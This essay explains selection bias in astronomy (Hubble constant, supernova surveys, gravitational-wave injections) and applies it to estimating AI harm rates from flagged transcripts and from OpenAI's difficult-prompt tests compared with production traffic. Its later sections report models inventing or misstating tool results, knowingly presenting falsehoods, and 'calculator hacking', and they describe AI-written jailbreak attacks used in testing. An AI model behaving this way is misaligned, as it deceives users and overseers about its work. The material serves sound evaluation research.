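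Comparing galaxies of different luminosities could separate the two explanations. A real rise in H₀ with distance would start at the same distance for all galaxies, while a rise caused by selection would start farther out for more luminous ones, which are visible at greater distances. Teerikorpi had found the second pattern in 1975, in galaxies sorted into luminosity classes by the appearance of their spiral arms. This is strong evidence that selection caused the rise, but it does not show what the true H₀ is.

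### Using only the range where the sample is complete

The simplest remedy is to use only galaxies so near that the flux limit removes almost none of that type. Sandage and Tammann (1975), in *Steps Toward the Hubble Constant. V. The Hubble Constant from Nearby Galaxies*, identified a bias in an enlarged sample and cut the sample to 71 galaxies. They reported H₀ as 57 ± 3 from nearby galaxies and 55 ± 6 from remote ones.

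They applied the same cut, at a recession speed of about 2,000 km/s, to every luminosity class. This discarded luminous galaxies at distances where the sample of their class was still complete, and kept some faint ones at distances where theirs was already incomplete. In 1976 Teerikorpi gave each class its own limit and obtained an H₀ of only 41 from the same data.

Teerikorpi and his colleagues later adapted the idea to the Tully-Fisher relation:

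1. They work out each galaxy's relative distance from its recession speed, after allowing for local motions such as the Milky Way's movement towards the Virgo cluster.
2. They calculate an H₀ for each galaxy from its speed and its Tully-Fisher distance.
3. They rescale the relative distances so that the flux limit affects all galaxies at the same point. A galaxy with a predicted luminosity 1 magnitude higher is visible 1.58 times as far away, so they divide its distance by 1.58.
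4. They plot H₀ against the rescaled distance. The plot is flat at first (the "plateau") and then rises as the bias sets in. They average only the flat part.

This method assumes that recession speed is proportional to distance and that the scatter is about the same at every rotation speed, but it needs no assumption about how densely galaxies fill space. It also discards most of the data. *Theoretical aspects of the inverse Tully-Fisher relation as a distance indicator* puts the plateau at 10% to 20% of a typical sample. *Hubble constant from sosie galaxies and HIPPARCOS geometrical calibration*, which used galaxies resembling the nearby spirals M31 and M81, had nine galaxies left. Those nine gave an H₀ of 60 ± 5, but extreme values for the distances of the calibrating galaxies could move it anywhere from 47 to 65.

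Removing the selection bias thus left the calibration unsettled. *The Malmquist bias and the value of H zero* (1986), which Teerikorpi co-authored, applied the plateau method to 395 galaxies. H₀ was 56 with Sandage and Tammann's older scale of local distances, 63 with their newer one, and 72 with de Vaucouleurs's distances. According to *Kinematics of the Local Universe. X*, de Vaucouleurs's calibration gives about 100 without the correction for selection. That correction therefore lowered H₀ from about 100 to 72, a difference of about 0.7 magnitudes, and switching to Sandage and Tammann's older scale lowered it from 72 to 56, a difference of about 0.55 magnitudes.

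### Fitting the relation in the inverse direction

In 1980 Paul Schechter proposed keeping the distant galaxies and using an inverse fit, which finds the average rotation speed of galaxies with a given luminosity. The usual, "direct" fit finds the average luminosity of galaxies with a given rotation speed. A small invented cluster shows why the choice of fit matters.

| Absolute magnitude | Fast rotators | Slow rotators |
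|---|---|---|
| −21 | 80 | 20 |
| −20 | 50 | 50 |
| −19 | 20 | 80 |

The direct fit averages down a column, which gives the fast rotators a mean absolute magnitude of −20.4. If the cluster is so far away that the flux limit removes the bottom row, their mean becomes −20.6. An astronomer who still expects −20.4 will place the cluster too near and get an H₀ about 10% too high.

The inverse fit works along the rows. The flux limit removes the whole bottom row but leaves the others intact, so 80% of the galaxies at −21 are still fast rotators, as are 50% of those at −20. To find the cluster's distance, the astronomer fits rotation speed against absolute magnitude in the calibrating galaxies, then plots the distant cluster's rotation speeds against apparent magnitude and slides one line along the magnitude axis until it lines up with the other. The length of the slide is m − M, which gives the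 distance. This distance is for the cluster as a whole, because the argument does not work for a single galaxy.

The method assumes that a galaxy's rotation speed affects whether it enters the sample only through its luminosity. Radio surveys can violate this assumption because fast rotation spreads the 21-centimetre signal over a wider range of frequencies, making a distant galaxy harder to detect. The method also assumes that the calibrating galaxies follow the same relation as the distant ones and that both are measured equally well. If the distant magnitudes are less accurate, the inverse fit makes H₀ too high.

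It also needs many calibrators. Martin Hendry and John Simmons calculated in 1994 that with fewer than about 40, the uncertainty in the slope is larger than the difference between the direct and inverse slopes. The two sets that Aaronson compared had 16 and 13. Astronomers are still refining these fits. *Mitigating Eddington and Malmquist Biases in Latent-Inclination Inference of the Tully-Fisher Relation* (2025) argues that some methods that account for Malmquist bias leave a form of Eddington bias, and proposes a Bayesian method to reduce both.

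### The Hubble Space Telescope's answer

In 2001 the Hubble Space Telescope Key Project reported an H₀ of 72. Its astronomers had measured distances to nearby galaxies using Cepheids, pulsating stars whose periods indicate their luminosity. They used these distances to recalibrate methods that reach farther, including the Tully-Fisher relation and supernovae.

The result, 72, was 44% above Tammann and Sandage's 50 and about a quarter below de Vaucouleurs's 95. Sandage's camp had been right that H₀ does not rise with distance and that selection had inflated the highest values, but 50 was too low, as de Vaucouleurs's camp had argued. Both camps had underestimated their uncertainty. *Local Velocity Field and the Hubble Constant*, a lecture defending the long scale, had cited nine independent methods in support of 50 ± 2, but the result was 22 higher, or 11 times the stated margin.

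Over-correction explains some of the low values, but not all of them. In 1997 Gonzalez and Faber calculated that Malmquist bias changed the distance to the Virgo cluster by only 3.5% to 6.5%, whereas corrections by Sandage and his co-workers had increased it by about half. Tammann and Sandage's value of 50 ± 7, however, came from supernovae, for which they considered the bias negligible and made no correction. The calibration of that value depended on just two supernovae.

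The Cepheid distances reduced the disagreement about calibration, which arguments about the flux limit could not have done. But Paturel and Teerikorpi (2005) argued in *The extragalactic Cepheid bias* that a strong selection effect might remain in the Cepheid method. In 2026 the Hubble constant is still in dispute but within a much narrower range, from about 67 when astronomers infer it from the cosmic microwave background to about 73 when they measure it with Cepheids and supernovae.

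Estimates from flagged transcripts can also be over-corrected. In the earlier example of a million conversations, inverse-probability weighting with the right detection probabilities recovers the true total of 1,110 harms. But suppose an investigator knows the system misses most mild harms and guesses that it catches 1% of them, when it actually catches 5%. Each of the 50 mild cases found then counts as 100 instead of 20, and the estimated total is 5,110, which is 4.6 times too high. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably expose the error, because it should contain about 11 harmful ones if the true total is 1,110 and about 51 if it is 5,110.

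## Supernovae and black-hole mergers, where detection probability can be calculated or measured

Inverse-probability weighting needs accurate detection probabilities, which supernova astronomers can often calculate from the inverse-square law. Physicists who study colliding black holes measure these probabilities by adding simulated collisions to their data and counting how many their searches find.

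### Schmidt's maximum volume

In 1968 Maarten Schmidt, an astronomer studying quasars, introduced a correction that starts by calculating how far away each detected object could have been before its flux fell below the limit. The volume of space within that distance is the object's maximum volume, V_max, and the object counts as 1/V_max in the luminosity function.

Suppose a survey covers everything within 1,000 megaparsecs, has a limit of apparent magnitude 23.5, and detects a supernova 500 megaparsecs away that peaks at magnitude 22.5. The survey could still have detected this supernova if it had looked one magnitude fainter, as it would at 1.58 times the distance, or 792 megaparsecs. A sphere of that radius holds half of the survey's volume, so an identical supernova at a random place in the survey would have a 50% chance of detection. Astronomers therefore count the detected supernova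 twice, to account for an identical one that was too far away to detect.

Weighting by 1/V_max is inverse-probability weighting. If objects fill a survey of volume V evenly, each has a detection probability of V_max / V, and dividing by that probability gives the same relative weights as 1/V_max. In the two-star sky, a bright star gets a weight of 1 and a faint star gets 1,000. A catalogue with 500 of each then represents 500 bright stars and 500,000 faint ones, which recovers the true ratio and the true mean luminosity of 1.1.

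The same arithmetic recovers the total in the example of a million conversations:

50 / 0.05 + 40 / 0.4 + 9 / 0.9 = 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110

The weights also restore the true mix of mild, moderate and severe harms, so they correct the average severity along with the rate.

Schmidt's method uses the luminosity of each object found, so unlike the formulas of Eddington and Malmquist, it doesn't require luminosities to follow a Gaussian. But it assumes that objects are equally common everywhere in the survey. If the observer lived in a crowded region, faint objects would seem more common than they are, because the survey finds them only nearby.

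### The explosions of massive stars

Grayling, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2022), in *Core-collapse Supernovae in the Dark Energy Survey*, used the method on supernovae that occur when a massive star's core collapses. The Dark Energy Survey searched 27 square degrees of sky over five seasons. After quality checks, the team had 69 Type II supernovae, which show hydrogen in their spectra, and 50 of Type Ibc, whose stars had lost most or all of their hydrogen before exploding.

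The sample extended to a redshift of 0.25 and included only supernovae with peak absolute magnitudes between −16 and −19.5. The team weighted each supernova by dividing the distance to the edge of the survey by the distance at which that supernova would have dropped below the limit, then cubing the result. Any supernova visible all the way to the edge got a weight of 1.

These weights were modest. The survey's limit was magnitude 23.5 in its shallow fields and 24.5 in its deep ones. In the shallow fields, a supernova of absolute magnitude −16 becomes too faint to detect at about two-thirds of the distance to the edge, which gives it a weight of roughly 3. In the deep fields it stays visible almost to the edge, so it needs hardly any correction. A real survey misses more and more supernovae as they get fainter, but the weights assume that it finds all of them down to a sharp limit and none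 below it. Grayling and colleagues moved their assumed limits by half a magnitude in either direction, and the luminosity distributions did not change significantly. The modest size of the weights helps to explain this stability.

Even after the weighting correction, the Type II supernovae in the Dark Energy Survey were more luminous than those in the Lick Observatory Supernova Search, a survey of about 5,000 nearby galaxies. The difference was significant at 3.0σ, meaning that chance alone would produce one as large only about once in 370 tries. Supernovae may have been more luminous in the past, when the more distant ones exploded, but the team thought simpler explanations were possible, such as different amounts of dust in the host galaxies.

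V_max also accounts for only one reason a supernova can be missing from a sample, which is that it was too faint to detect. The Lick search monitored massive, luminous galaxies, so it found too few supernovae in small galaxies, however bright the supernovae were. The Dark Energy Survey sample required a redshift from a spectrum, which the team estimated it had for only 75% to 90% of the host galaxies of the core-collapse supernovae the survey observed. Some of the other host galaxies were too faint for a reliable spectrum, so a supernova in one of them could be bright enough to detect and still be left out of the sample.

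The team left another published collection out of the comparison because its supernovae came from many instruments and surveys, and the team had no good way to calculate V_max without knowing the magnitude limit of each. A collection of harmful transcripts from news reports, social media and company files has the same problem.

### Simulated signals in real data

Two black holes that orbit each other and merge emit gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space very slightly as they pass. The LIGO detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan can detect these waves. Heavier black holes produce stronger waves, and in the simplest theory the volume of space in which a merger is detectable grows as the mass to the power 2.5. By this rule, a merger of two black holes of 35 solar masses each is detectable in about 23 times as much space as a merger of two black holes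 of 10 solar masses each.

The simple theory is too crude for an accurate correction, because the chance of detection also depends on the tilt of the orbit, the spins of the black holes, which detectors are running and how noisy they are at the time. It also depends on the search software. The catalogue paper for *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the fifth major version of the detectors' joint list of events, describes four search programs that often assign different significance to the same weak signal.

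The collaborations therefore measure the detection probability with simulated signals, known as injections:

1. They simulate mergers with many combinations of mass, spin and distance, and use general relativity to predict the signal from each.
2. They add these signals to data that the detectors really recorded.
3. They run the same search programs that produced the catalogue.
4. They count an injection as recovered if at least one program ranks it so highly that noise would produce something similar less than once a year.

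The recovered fraction reflects interference, gaps in the data and software quirks, including effects that nobody could have put into a formula. According to LIGO's plain-language summary, matter between the source and the Earth hardly affects gravitational waves, so their selection effects are easier to model than those of light.

The population paper for *GWTC-5.0* (2026) uses about 1.21 million recovered injections from the third and fourth observing runs. For the first two runs, it uses an approximation that needs less computation and counts any simulated signal above a fixed strength as detected.

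### From detected masses to the true population

The catalogue paper gives masses for 104 mergers from the latest observing period. The heavier black hole has a median mass of about 34 solar masses, and it is between 8 and 15 solar masses in only 23 of the mergers (22%). After correcting for selection, the population paper puts 60% or 72% of all black-hole mergers in that range, depending on the statistical model. If the corrected figures are right, a merger in this range is roughly five to nine times less likely to be detected than the average merger outside it. The comparison is rough because the corrected figures also use earlier observations.

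To get from one set of figures to the other, the population paper proposes many possible populations and asks how well each one explains the detections. For a proposed population, let N be the total number of mergers that occurred while the detectors were running, n the number detected, and ξ the fraction that the detectors should find. The probability of the data is then proportional to

N^n × e^(−ξN) × (the fit of the population to each detected merger, multiplied together)

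The collaborations use the same injections to calculate ξ for every proposed population, so they do not have to simulate each one separately. They give more weight to injections that would be common in a given population and less to those that would be rare, then find the weighted fraction that the searches recovered.

For a given mix of masses, the formula is largest when N = n / ξ. If the searches should find 1% of mergers and they found 90, the best estimate of the total is 9,000. Putting this value into the formula replaces the first two terms with 1/ξ^n, which in effect divides the fit of each detected merger by ξ. A population of mostly heavy black holes may fit the catalogue well, but its high ξ removes much of that advantage. The fraction ξ is the average detection probability, written as α in the general rule for selected samples.

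A small example shows that the formula agrees with simple weighting. Suppose the searches find 20% of heavy mergers and 1% of light ones, and the catalogue has 60 heavy and 30 light. Weighting gives 60 / 0.2 = 300 heavy mergers and 30 / 0.01 = 3,000 light ones, for a total of 3,300. The formula reaches its maximum at the same mix of 10 light mergers for every heavy one. That mix has a ξ of 2.7%, so the 90 detected mergers again imply a total of 3,300.

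The longer method is necessary because the masses are uncertain. In one merger in the catalogue, the larger black hole has a mass of about 28 Suns, with a 90% range of 18 to 37. No single statistical weight is right for this merger, so the formula averages over the possible masses. Some entries may not be mergers. The population paper estimates that about 10 of its 267 events are noise.

The collaborations also discard information to keep the detection probability known. They leave out mergers that other research groups found in the same data, because the injections did not pass through those groups' searches. They also leave out a strong candidate that they found themselves in the engineering run just before the latest observations, to avoid possible bias from human choices about which data to use.

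### The dispute over dark energy

A tiny error in the selection correction can sometimes change the conclusion. Type Ia supernovae, exploding white dwarf stars, have similar peak luminosities once astronomers adjust for colour and how long they stay bright. They use these supernovae to measure distances, and so to trace how the expansion of the universe has changed. The expansion is accelerating, and physicists call the cause dark energy. In the simplest theory, the density of dark energy is constant.

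In 2024 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies, reported signs that dark energy changes over time. Efstathiou (2024), in *Evolving Dark Energy or Supernovae Systematics?*, pointed out that the strength of the evidence depended on which supernovae the analysis included. With the Pantheon+ compilation, the significance was about 2.5σ, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a signal roughly 1 time in 80. With five years of supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, it was 3.9σ, or about 1 time in 10,000.

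Both catalogues use simulations to correct for selection. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) explains the procedure. The team simulates supernovae with known distances, applies a model of the survey's selection, and compares the estimated distances of those that pass with their true distances. It then averages the errors among simulated supernovae of similar redshift, colour, duration and host-galaxy mass, and uses these averages to correct the distances of real supernovae.

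Efstathiou compared supernovae that appear in both the Dark Energy Survey and Pantheon+ catalogues. The two catalogues' magnitudes differed on average by 0.01 for 145 distant supernovae and by 0.05 for 118 nearby ones from the largest shared survey. Relative to the distant supernovae, the nearby ones were therefore about 0.04 magnitude fainter in the Dark Energy Survey catalogue than in Pantheon+, equivalent to a 2% difference in distance. When Efstathiou subtracted 0.04 from the nearby supernovae's magnitudes, the evidence for changing dark energy in the Dark Energy Survey data was no longer significant.

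Such a small offset matters because the nearby and distant supernovae come from different surveys. *BAO vs. SN evidence for evolving dark energy* (2024) counted only three supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey at redshifts below 0.1. Almost all the others in that range came from older surveys. An error that affects only one of the surveys therefore looks like a change in the universe over time.

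The Dark Energy Survey team replied in *Comparing the DES-SN5YR and Pantheon+ SN cosmology analyses* (2025). It confirmed the offset, at 0.042 magnitude, and divided it into four parts:

| Source of the difference | Magnitudes |
|---|---|
| Different selection of the distant supernovae | 0.016 |
| A newer model of why supernovae vary in luminosity | 0.008 |
| Better estimates of the masses of host galaxies | 0.010 |
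| Unexplained | 0.008 |

The part due to selection is not an error in either catalogue. From the Dark Energy Survey, Pantheon+ took only supernovae whose type astronomers had confirmed with a spectrum, which is easier for bright ones. The later catalogue classified most of its supernovae from their changing brightness alone, so it included many more. *Dynamic or Systematic?* (2025) points out that the same supernova should get a different correction in each catalogue. The correction depends on what else could have entered the sample. Likewise, if a classifier has a 5% chance of flagging a harmful conversation and a user has a 0.5% chance of complaining about it, the conversation needs a weight of 20 in a collection of flagged conversations and 200 in a collection of complaints.

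The team attributed the next two parts to improvements in its analysis and saw no reason to change its results. Efstathiou found this explanation "not entirely satisfactory". Astronomers do not fully understand why supernovae vary or how their host galaxies affect them, yet the selection corrections depend on models of both. The team had also calculated every part of the table within a single simulation framework, for which nobody had published an independent test. The objection is reasonable, because simulating a model of selection does not test whether the model is right.

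Later work revised the calibration but not the treatment of selection. *Dynamic or Systematic?* reports that updated measurements of the nearby supernovae and a retrained model of how supernovae brighten and fade weakened the evidence that dark energy changes over time. The team's own reanalysis also updated the calibration but still used simulations to correct for selection. Efstathiou was therefore right that the evidence was sensitive to small mismatches between nearby and distant supernovae, but this does not show that the selection correction was at fault.

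### Zero and very small detection probabilities

Weighting the objects in a sample cannot correct for kinds of object that are missing from it entirely. Grayling and colleagues declined to use a collection of 25 Type Ibc supernovae for roughly this reason. All were brighter than magnitude −17.5, which suggested that only the most luminous had been included. Their own results cover only supernovae brighter than −16. In one of their comparison samples, from the Zwicky Transient Facility, Type II supernovae were not clearly becoming rarer at that limit, so the sample alone could not show which luminosity was most common.

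An empty part of a catalogue may mean that such objects do not exist or that the search could not have found them. Injecting simulated signals into the data can distinguish the two. The *GWTC-5.0* population paper notes that a lack of detections can be highly informative where the detectors are sensitive. A lack of detections shows nothing where nobody has tested the sensitivity. The paper's map of masses is blank for black holes above 60 solar masses paired with objects below 3 solar masses, because an earlier set of injections had too few signals there.

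Injections also test only the kinds of signal that researchers simulate. The population paper assumes nearly circular orbits, both in interpreting mergers and in calculating how many the searches miss. If some black holes merge on elongated orbits and the searches often miss them, the recovered fraction of simulated circular mergers will not show this, however many are simulated.

When the detection probability is very small but not zero, weighting is right on average but can be badly wrong in any one survey. Suppose the million conversations also contained 100 harms of a subtle kind, each with a 0.1% chance of being flagged. About nine times in ten, the system would flag none of them, and the weighted estimate for this kind would be zero. Most of the rest of the time, it would flag exactly one, which would count as 1,000. The estimates would average 100, the true number, but none would be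 close to it.

Supernovae of Type IIn, which shine as their debris hits gas that the star shed earlier, could produce the same problem. Ransome and Villar (2024), in *Unveiling the Diversity of Type IIn Supernovae via Systematic Light Curve Modeling*, cite examples with peak magnitudes from about −14 to −21. In nearby space, a survey can detect the brightest of these across about 16,000 times as much volume as the faintest. A single faint one would carry as much weight as 16,000 of the brightest, so the estimated average would depend mostly on whether the survey caught it.

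Gravitational-wave astronomers have this difficulty with neutron stars, which are much lighter than most black holes and so produce weaker waves. The *GWTC-5.0* population paper includes only two mergers between neutron stars, and estimates that between 5 and 155 occur each year per cubic gigaparsec, a thirtyfold range. The range for black-hole mergers is 27.5 to 49.4. Pairs of neutron stars may therefore merge more often than pairs of black holes, even though they make up less than 1% of the catalogue. The collaborations also normally reject any proposed population if their injections give too noisy an estimate of how well it fits.

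No equivalent of the inverse-square law gives the probability that a harmful transcript will be flagged, so an operator would have to measure it, for example by passing harmful conversations of known severity through the flagging system and counting how many it flags. If the system catches 5% of mild harms, a test with 100 of them would produce about five flags, and chance would make the measured rate uncertain by about 44% of its value. The estimated number of mild harms would be at least as uncertain. Reducing the uncertainty in the measured rate to 10% of its value would take about 1,900 test conversations.

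The test conversations would also have to resemble real harmful conversations, including kinds that the operator has not thought of. The test would work only for automatic systems such as classifiers, because artificial conversations cannot show how often real users would have complained.

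## OpenAI's difficult prompts compared with its production traffic

OpenAI has graded the same models on deliberately difficult prompts and in ordinary use, so its results show directly how much this kind of selection changes a measured rate of harm. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, broke the rules on harassment in 21% of its answers to difficult prompts and in about 0.06% of its answers to ordinary users. For two other kinds of harm, the difficult prompts gave too low a rate, because the model passed all of them but sometimes failed in ordinary use.

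### Two measurements of the same model

OpenAI calls the difficult test Challenging Prompts. According to Williams and colleagues, it consists of prompts from real conversations that had led a model to misbehave. The new model answers them, and OpenAI reports the share of answers that comply with its rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic (the conversations real users have with a released model). OpenAI made the test difficult because its models had come close to perfect scores on an older test, which could no longer show much difference between them.

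Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues propose, starts from ordinary conversations:

1. They take a uniform sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They remove the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
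4. A language model grades each reply against a fixed list of categories. The share of replies that fail is the forecast for that category.
5. After the release, the same graders measure real conversations with the new model.

Every eligible message has the same chance of entering the sample, whether or not it leads to harm, so this step does not bias the rate.

The study covers 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 11 disallowed content categories.

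The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it looked at the production results, although people had been using the model for weeks by then. For the earlier releases, the team made its forecasts retrospectively.

### How far apart the two rates are

Both rates are the share of answers that break a rule, so a failure rate of 21.0% on difficult prompts equals 21,000 per 100,000 answers. That is about 330 times the production rate of 63.4 per 100,000. The table gives this ratio for every category that has both figures. "Violence" here means graphic depictions, while the two "wrongdoing" categories cover help with crimes.

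| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 production answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
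| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single multiplier converts one column into the other. Even without the two zeros, the largest ratio between them is 20 times the smallest. The harms also rank differently on the difficult prompts than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed about two and a half times as often on difficult prompts about violence as on those about sexual content, but in ordinary use violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence.

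A separate factor for each category would not solve the problem, because the factors change from model to model. For hate, the ratio was about 1,030 with GPT-5 and 120 with GPT-5.2. Applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.2's score would have predicted 2 violations per 100,000 answers, but the production rate was 17.8. The ratio for violence was steadier, between about 800 and 1,280 across the four models.

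The zeros are a different kind of error, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. They may also reflect a small test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives later models extremism scores of 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981, which are consistent with four, two and one failures on 53 prompts. If GPT-5.4 faced the same 53 prompts and passed them all, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 5.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

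### Do the graders and safeguards match?

The two measurements use the same broad categories, and Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards. Errors by those graders could change individual ratios but are unlikely to explain gaps this large. If the graders caught every violation on difficult prompts and only half of those in production, the true ratio for harassment would still be about 165.

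Changes to the test over time are a bigger problem. In the March card, GPT-5.1 failed on 16.3% of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing and GPT-5.2 on 7.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, gives the same two models failure rates of 1.0% and 0.7%. OpenAI had described GPT-5.4's perfect score in the March card as a statistically significant improvement, but the April figures for the older models left little room for improvement. OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that it tests the latest versions of its older models.

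The April card also gives GPT-5.5 a failure rate of 13.2% for hate. OpenAI investigated and found that requests to translate hateful text had caused this result, and that such translations do not break its rules.

OpenAI runs the difficult prompts on the model alone, whereas other safety systems also affect what ChatGPT users receive. Some of the gap between the rates could therefore come from those systems rather than the choice of prompts.

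The March card includes early simulation forecasts for the model without other safeguards, which allow a rough check. The forecasts were 46.6 violations per 100,000 answers for harassment, 47.1 for sexual content and 13.3 for violence. Using them in place of the production rates gives nonzero ratios from about 130 for violent wrongdoing to 1,270 for violence. This narrows the range from twentyfold to tenfold, which is still far too wide for a single conversion factor.

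OpenAI expected production rates to be lower than these early forecasts because safeguards would block some violations. Williams and colleagues later measured higher production rates than forecast in 10 of the 11 content categories. Other errors in the forecasts evidently outweighed any effect of the safeguards.

### Prompts that an earlier model failed

Choosing prompts because a model has failed on them affects that model and its successors differently. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so if a prompt leads to a harmful answer one time in ten and a tester saves it after seeing one, the same model will probably pass when the tester tries again. As with Eddington bias, the selection picks up chance fluctuations as well as real weaknesses. This may partly explain why GPT-5 failed on no more than 24.1% of the difficult prompts in any category, although each prompt had once led some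 model to misbehave.

A new model may also fail on prompts that the old model handled safely. Suppose the old model gives 100 harmful answers in a million conversations, 80 of them to requests for violent stories and 20 to requests for insults. The developer turns all 100 prompts into a test and trains a new model, which fails on only 8 of the requests for violent stories but still fails on all 20 requests for insults. The new model also gives harmful answers to 100 requests for jokes that the old one handled safely.

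Failures fall from 100 to 28 on the difficult test but rise from 100 to 128 in ordinary use. The test contains no jokes because the old model had not failed on any, so reweighting the test's prompts cannot reveal the increase.

The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 followed a similar pattern. Failures on difficult prompts fell in every category except extremism, where both models had none. But in production, sexual content violations rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers and violent wrongdoing rose from 19.7 to 24.9, while violence barely changed. Choosing the difficult prompts from old failures could have hidden these increases. But deployment simulation also wrongly forecast a fall in all three categories, so a change in what users asked for or in the product itself could also explain them.

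OpenAI has acknowledged this effect in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacks written by AI models that were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fewer of these attacks than Astra did, which OpenAI describes as expected. Half the attacks came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which helps rule out the possibility that Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers. The comparison still favours Astra, however, because the attacks were designed to defeat the older models.

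Another OpenAI test uses conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 on these conversations, but was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. Better training could produce this result, but so could selection, because the conversations were chosen for errors that earlier models had made, and a different model may not be especially likely to make the same ones.

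Testers can also remove prompts that their models already handle well. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI started with an academic set of jailbreaks and dropped the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely. This raises every model's failure rate and makes differences between models easier to see. But if a later model failed on one of the dropped examples, the test would not detect it.

### Forecasting whether harm will rise or fall

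A difficult test might still be useful if it showed whether a new model was better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues checked this for nine categories across three changes of model, which gave 27 comparisons. Deployment simulation correctly forecast whether the production rate would rise or fall in 20 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 16. In the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7.

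The larger gap depends heavily on extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 comparisons. All four models scored 0.0% for extremism on the difficult prompts, and the team counted each tie as a wrong forecast. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and Challenging Prompts in seven. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, both methods were right in seven of nine comparisons when changes of every size are included.

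The team also tried to convert scores on difficult prompts into production rates. For each category, it fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(production rate) = a × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + b

If a is 1, the two rates keep a constant ratio. If a is 0.5, the production rate doubles when the rate on the difficult prompts quadruples. The team then used GPT-5.4's score in the equation to forecast its production rate.

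The line has two unknowns, a and b, and is fitted to only three models, so it can easily be wrong. Repeating the fit with the published rates puts a at about 0.4 for violence, but about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1.0 for sexual content. When a is negative, a worse score on the difficult prompts predicts fewer violations in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 scored worse than GPT-5.2 on sexual content, so the equation predicted a fall from 88.7 to 53.9 violations per 100,000 answers, but the rate rose to 110.2.

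The table compares these fitted forecasts with deployment simulation and with the rate for GPT-5.2. All figures are violations per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.4 in production | Simulation | Fit to difficult prompts | GPT-5.2 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
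| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Simulation came closer than the fitted conversion in six of the nine categories. The fitted conversion did worse in five categories than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It did worst in the two categories where GPT-5.4 had passed every difficult prompt.

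The statistical evidence that simulation beats the fitted conversion is weaker than it first appeared. The blind forecasts gave a p-value of 0.006, so a difference at least this favourable to simulation would be unlikely if neither method were better. After seeing the production results, the team found that it had miscalculated the fitted forecasts. Correcting the error improved those forecasts and raised the p-value to 0.047. This is still below the conventional threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory.

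### Where deployment simulation fell short

Simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The average depended heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. Simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, with 198 cases predicted per 100,000 answers and 207 found in production. But it also predicted that cases of knowingly presenting false information as true would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, and they rose to 322.

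Simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most when a company is deciding whether to release a model. But the company does not know beforehand which rates will change a lot, so it cannot use simulation only for those categories.

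The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the production rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own production conversations again. This did not reproduce the production rate, as a faithful simulation should have, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

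The sample of conversations was therefore not the main cause of the largest errors, but it includes only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the models directly. People who plan to misuse a model may be more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, in which case the production rates in the ratios above are too low. The size of this effect can't be measured from the sample alone.

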